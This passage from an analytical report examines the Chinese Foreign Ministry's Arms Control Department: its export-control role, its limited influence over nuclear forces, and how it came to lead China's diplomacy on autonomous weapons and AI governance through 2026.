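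A company that wanted to export a dual-use missile part, for example, first had to register with the Commerce Ministry. It then applied for a license and supplied certificates stating who would use the part and for what. The Commerce Ministry had 45 days to decide and could ask the Foreign Ministry for its view. If the sale might significantly affect national security or the public interest, the application went to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, and the time limit no longer applied. After approval, the Commerce Ministry issued the license and notified customs, which inspected the goods.

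The arms control department assessed whether a sale was compatible with China's commitments and how much diplomatic trouble it would cause, especially with the United States. Its officials sometimes advised companies against sales that were legal in China but might bring US sanctions. The department could ask an embassy to investigate a buyer, and it had a file on some 300 end users worldwide. The file was probably useful because the Commerce Ministry had no computerized database of end users and only eight to ten people in the division that controlled sensitive exports.

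In an emergency, the Foreign Ministry could also issue a "red letter" document telling companies and provincial authorities to stop an export, even of goods not on a control list.

China relied largely on foreign intelligence, mainly American and British, to learn of illegal exports before they left the country. The department passed these tips to the Commerce Ministry, which investigated with customs and the police. In 2003, for instance, the Chinese authorities used American intelligence to stop a shipment to North Korea of tributyl phosphate, a chemical that can help extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. The Foreign Ministry had once led these investigations, but by 2005 it no longer did.

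The department probably had the least influence over exports of finished weapons. COSTIND was responsible for both promoting the defense industries and licensing their exports, and the regulations required it to consult other agencies only on "important" sales, a term they did not define.

The Export Control Law of 2020 brought the separate regulations under one statute and covers re-exports, goods in transit and related services as well as direct exports. In a report for a research network funded by the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe a shift in the purpose of export controls from non-proliferation toward economic statecraft. In October 2025, for example, the Commerce Ministry announced controls on some technologies for processing rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

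The department has less to offer in a case like that. No arms control treaty governs whom China supplies with rare-earth technology, and the Commerce Ministry can judge the effect on trade itself. Exports that might contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons still raise the same questions as before, and export control is still in the department's official mandate. The department has probably kept its advisory role on those exports as the control system has grown. However, the file of 300 end users and the procedures in the table date from 2005 and may have changed a good deal.

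### Does it have a say over nuclear forces?

The formal structure suggests that the Arms Control Department has little say over the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. After 1998 the General Armaments Department determined what weapons the PLA needed and managed them until they left service. According to Hsu, even some of the military's own arms control experts felt in the late 1990s that they had little access to information about plutonium and enriched uranium production. The Foreign Ministry is unlikely to have had more.

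More recent accounts of Chinese decision-making, by Yun Sun and Cabestan, describe leaders as depending on the ministries' reports and expertise. If they do, the department could warn them that a larger arsenal might alarm China's neighbors or damage its position in the NPT. But both accounts describe foreign policy. Decisions about forces go through the Central Military Commission, where the Foreign Ministry has no authority. Xi chairs both that commission and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, so a serious disagreement between the diplomats and the PLA might have to go to him to be settled.

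The test ban is the best example of Chinese diplomats helping to limit the country's weapons development. It helped that a treaty was being negotiated to a deadline and that China was the only country still testing. Today no negotiation is under way that would cap China's arsenal, so the department has few occasions to ask the PLA for restraint.

So the assumption is probably right about the number of warheads and missiles. It is too strong for nuclear policy in general, since the department helps present the no-first-use pledge and prepares China's answers to proposals for talks. Those answers can also protect the build-up. In April 2026, for example, Sun rejected a multilateral dialogue on nuclear arms control in which other countries could have pressed China to limit its forces.

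## How did artificial intelligence become part of its work?

The department's work on AI also began with the PLA's weapons. At the CCW talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats had to say what limits China would accept on autonomous weapons the PLA might one day use.

### Autonomous weapons

CCW members started discussing these weapons in 2014. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on them, modeled on the treaty's existing protocol against blinding lasers.

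By April 2018 China was more cautious. It submitted a new position paper to the treaty's group of governmental experts, this time without the call for a protocol, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. China also proposed that a lethal autonomous weapon has five features:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
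- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop in ways that people did not expect.

A few days later the Chinese delegation called for a ban on using such weapons, though not on developing them. The ban would have covered almost nothing, because China's definition included only weapons that their operators could not switch off, and few commanders would want one. A drone that chose its own targets would have been exempt if its operator could recall it.

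The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists the paper only as a submission by China in its archive, *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The department probably at least cleared the paper, since guiding the Geneva mission is one of its duties. The PLA had strong reasons to help draft it, and PLA officers had belonged to China's disarmament delegations since the 1980s.

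China returned to the five features in its 2022 *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, now proposing to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. As the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out, a weapon would need all five features to be prohibited. Any other weapon would need only "appropriate" human involvement, which leaves armies plenty of room for autonomy. A narrow ban might still be a useful first step, because the expert group needs consensus, but it would not restrict the systems that armies are most likely to want.

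In October 2025 a Chinese diplomat told the First Committee that the CCW was the best place for these talks and that China would support negotiating a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe". The Chinese government's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* adds the condition that countries first agree on a definition and on which weapons to regulate. Countries had been arguing about the definition for a decade, so this condition could postpone a treaty indefinitely.

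### From military AI to AI in general

Li Song, then the disarmament ambassador, presented China's next two AI papers. On December 13, 2021, he brought one on military AI to a CCW review conference and called it China's first proposal for regulating the subject, according to Xinhua (2021). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked countries not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage". It called for weapons to stay under human control, for people to be able to suspend them at any time, and for rules whose strictness varied by type of system, but it did not propose a ban.

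Part of the 2021 paper already dealt with issues other than weapons. In it, China asked rich countries to help poorer ones govern AI and objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

Li presented the other paper, on AI ethics, to the CCW's annual meeting on November 16, 2022 (Xinhua, 2022). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) called on governments to set ethical rules for AI, protect personal data and make developers test for bias. It also called for an international agreement on AI ethics. Apart from a reference to the 2021 paper, almost none of it concerned weapons, so it was an odd subject for a weapons conference. Li presented it two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China was not reacting to the chatbot boom.

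Xi himself announced the next text in October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a general statement of policy. In it, China proposed testing AI systems according to their risk, giving all countries equal rights to develop AI, and discussing an international AI institution at the UN. In the one sentence on military AI, China asked countries to be "prudent and responsible".

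None of the three texts names its drafters, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of the department's documents does little to identify them. In early 2024, the list included Xi's initiative but neither of the papers that Li had presented in Geneva.

The wording is better evidence that the three texts are connected. In both papers China warned against the "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences" and called for "tiered and categorized" regulation or management. The 2023 text has nearly the same phrase, "tiered and category-based management", and repeats a complaint from 2021 about countries "drawing ideological lines". Either the same people worked on all three or later drafters borrowed from earlier texts. The department probably coordinated the two Geneva papers. It may well have contributed to the 2023 initiative, but a text for Xi to announce would normally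 have needed approval well above the department and contributions from other ministries.

The department's move into civilian AI had a precedent in its work on data security, which is no closer to traditional arms control than AI ethics is. Its document list includes the Global Initiative on Data Security of September 2020, in which China proposed rules on personal information, companies' storage of data abroad and the security of supply chains.

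Export controls also connected AI to the department's older work. In October 2021 China submitted its first resolution on the peaceful uses of technology to the First Committee, asking countries to remove "undue restrictions" on trade. A year later the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used for AI. China's arms control diplomats were therefore already arguing against such barriers when China objected to them in its AI papers. In a single speech to the First Committee, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, set out principles for military AI, and then turned to export controls and the resolution.

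### Sun's AI post and Wang Lei's cyber post

Sun was the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs by October 20, 2025, when he spoke at a workshop in Shanghai on AI capacity building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI). He said AI should not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). It is unclear when the ministry created the post, or whether Sun was the first to hold it.

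Sun's speeches suggest that the post covers nearly all of China's AI diplomacy. On August 21, he spoke in Xi'an to an audience that included the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). He discussed economic growth and open-source AI before turning to safety, and did not discuss military AI. He also described how AI was helping to restore the Terracotta Army, the clay soldiers from the tomb of China's first emperor.

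Wang Lei's post dates back to at least 2013, and Fu Cong held it that year and in 2014. In fall 2019 Wang led China's delegation to a UN working group on cybersecurity, where he spoke about supply chain security and international law in cyberspace. By May 2026 his title had changed from Coordinator for Cyber Affairs to Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs.

Wang seems to handle how countries behave toward each other's networks and data, and Sun seems to handle AI as a technology. Their work must overlap on AI-assisted hacking. In March 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted remarks on the department's page about American use of AI in cyberattacks on China, and in Xi'an Sun mentioned AI models that could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. "Digital affairs" could also include a good deal of AI policy.

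Sun, who handles AI, is the department's director-general. Wang Lei, who handles cyber affairs, is apparently less senior, since he is not among the leaders named on the department's page. Sun's second title is also useful when he speaks about subjects such as museums or economic development, which would be odd topics for the head of arms control.

### Who else handles AI

More senior officials take over at the most important meetings. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*. That July, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke for the ministry at a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

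Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Sun had answered questions at a press conference beforehand, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026). On July 31 Assistant Minister Liu Bin watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign the agreement establishing the new AI cooperation organization, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

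AI talks with the United States can go to another department. In May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. They discussed the technology's risks and global governance, according to Sun Chenghao's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Yang Tao, then director-general of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The ministry evidently treated the meeting as part of the relationship with Washington, even though the arms control department had been writing about AI for years.

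The department does not regulate AI inside China either. In Xi'an, Sun cited China's interim rules on generative AI to a foreign audience as evidence that the country takes safety seriously. Seven government bodies had issued those rules in 2023, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The others were responsible for economic planning, education, science, industry, policing and broadcasting. The Foreign Ministry was not one of the seven.

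The PLA decides which military AI systems to develop and how to use them, and it can explain its policy without the diplomats. After Xi announced the 2023 initiative, Defense Ministry spokesman Wu Qian called for weapons to remain under human control and cited China's two position papers, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. His statement closely matched the diplomats' position, which could mean that the two ministries had agreed on a text or that Wu was repeating a position Xi had approved.

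### What China says about military AI

In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that people must take "ultimate responsibility" for the use of AI in war and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. It also promised that China would not join an AI arms race. The Chinese government gave no figures or inspection measures that would let another country check this promise.

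In the same passage of the white paper, the government committed to advancing China's "military intelligence", by which it meant building AI into the armed forces, not spying. It also promised quality controls, a system for responding to risks, and training in military ethics. But it did not repeat the 2021 paper's point that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. The omission may be unimportant in a short summary, but that requirement was one of the few specific enough to affect how engineers design a weapon.

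In February 2026, Li Chijiang, then a deputy director-general of the department, led China's delegation to a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. He promised restraint but also said that China would continue to modernize its forces with AI. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI. Neither China nor the United States signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

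Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang suggested that China found the declaration vague and feared it would preserve the leading countries' advantage in the technology. Jin also thought that China wanted to stay free to develop military AI while it caught up. This interpretation is consistent with the white paper, but it is not an official explanation.

Chinese diplomats repeated the main points at the UN. In April 2025 China submitted a paper on military AI, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), for a General Assembly study. Shen told a UN meeting on June 15, 2026, that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In other words, countries would not give up the technology,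 so regulation would have to guide it.

Sun then gave the First Committee four principles on October 8, in a statement that the ministry posted the next day. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) lists them as human control, responsible use, "differentiated regulation" and "inclusive consultation". Sun also warned against using AI to seek "absolute military superiority" and supported a UN role in developing rules. Most of this was already in the 2021 paper, although AI had changed greatly in the five years since. For instance, "differentiated regulation" looks like a shorter name for the "tiered and categorized" rules that China had proposed in 2021.

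### The dialogues and decisions of fall 2026

The department's part in three later events is unclear. In September 2026 the United States announced a new AI dialogue with China, and in November Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. On November 21 governments at the Geneva weapons talks agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. None of the ten latest documents on the department's Foreign Ministry page later that month concerned these events. This is weak evidence that the department was not involved, because its earlier list had left out even the 2021 and 2022 papers.

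The department most likely had a role in the Geneva decision. Autonomous weapons are an established part of its work. Li Chijiang, who had led the delegation in A Coruña, was already speaking for China as disarmament ambassador in October, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), and China's instructions for the talks would normally have come through his old department. It is unknown whether the department favored the decision or had to persuade the PLA to accept it.

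Its role in the two exchanges with the United States is harder to guess. Sun would be an obvious person to consult about an AI dialogue, but based on the 2024 precedent, the department for North America could lead it. The arms control department may only have supplied briefing papers for a meeting between presidents.

### Why this department?

Perhaps China assigned AI to the department because it regards the technology as a security matter. AI entered the department's work through weapons, and the 2025 white paper groups it with outer space and cyberspace. Mokry described the result as arms control becoming a "multidomain governance project". Security also features prominently in Sun's speeches.

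But the white paper's section on AI covers only military applications. When Chinese officials talk about AI in general, they give at least as much attention to growth, access for poorer countries and China's influence over the rules as to security. At home, the government divides responsibility for AI among agencies that handle industry, science, education and other subjects. If China saw AI mainly as a security problem, its diplomats would probably spend less time promoting open-source models and AI for developing countries.

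The alternative explanation is that the department took on AI because it had the people who negotiated at the UN. This better explains the ethics paper, since Li Song was already discussing AI with the CCW's members and the ministry could present a civilian policy there without waiting for a new forum. But it is incomplete, because other parts of the ministry also work with the UN. The department for international organizations could have taken over AI once the subject became mostly civilian.

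The arms control diplomats stood out for their years of work on autonomous weapons, cybersecurity, data and export controls, all of which overlap with AI. That experience seems the best explanation for why they kept the subject as it grew, though they first got it because of security. Learning why the ministry made Sun the coordinator might change this judgment, especially if it considered giving the post to another department.
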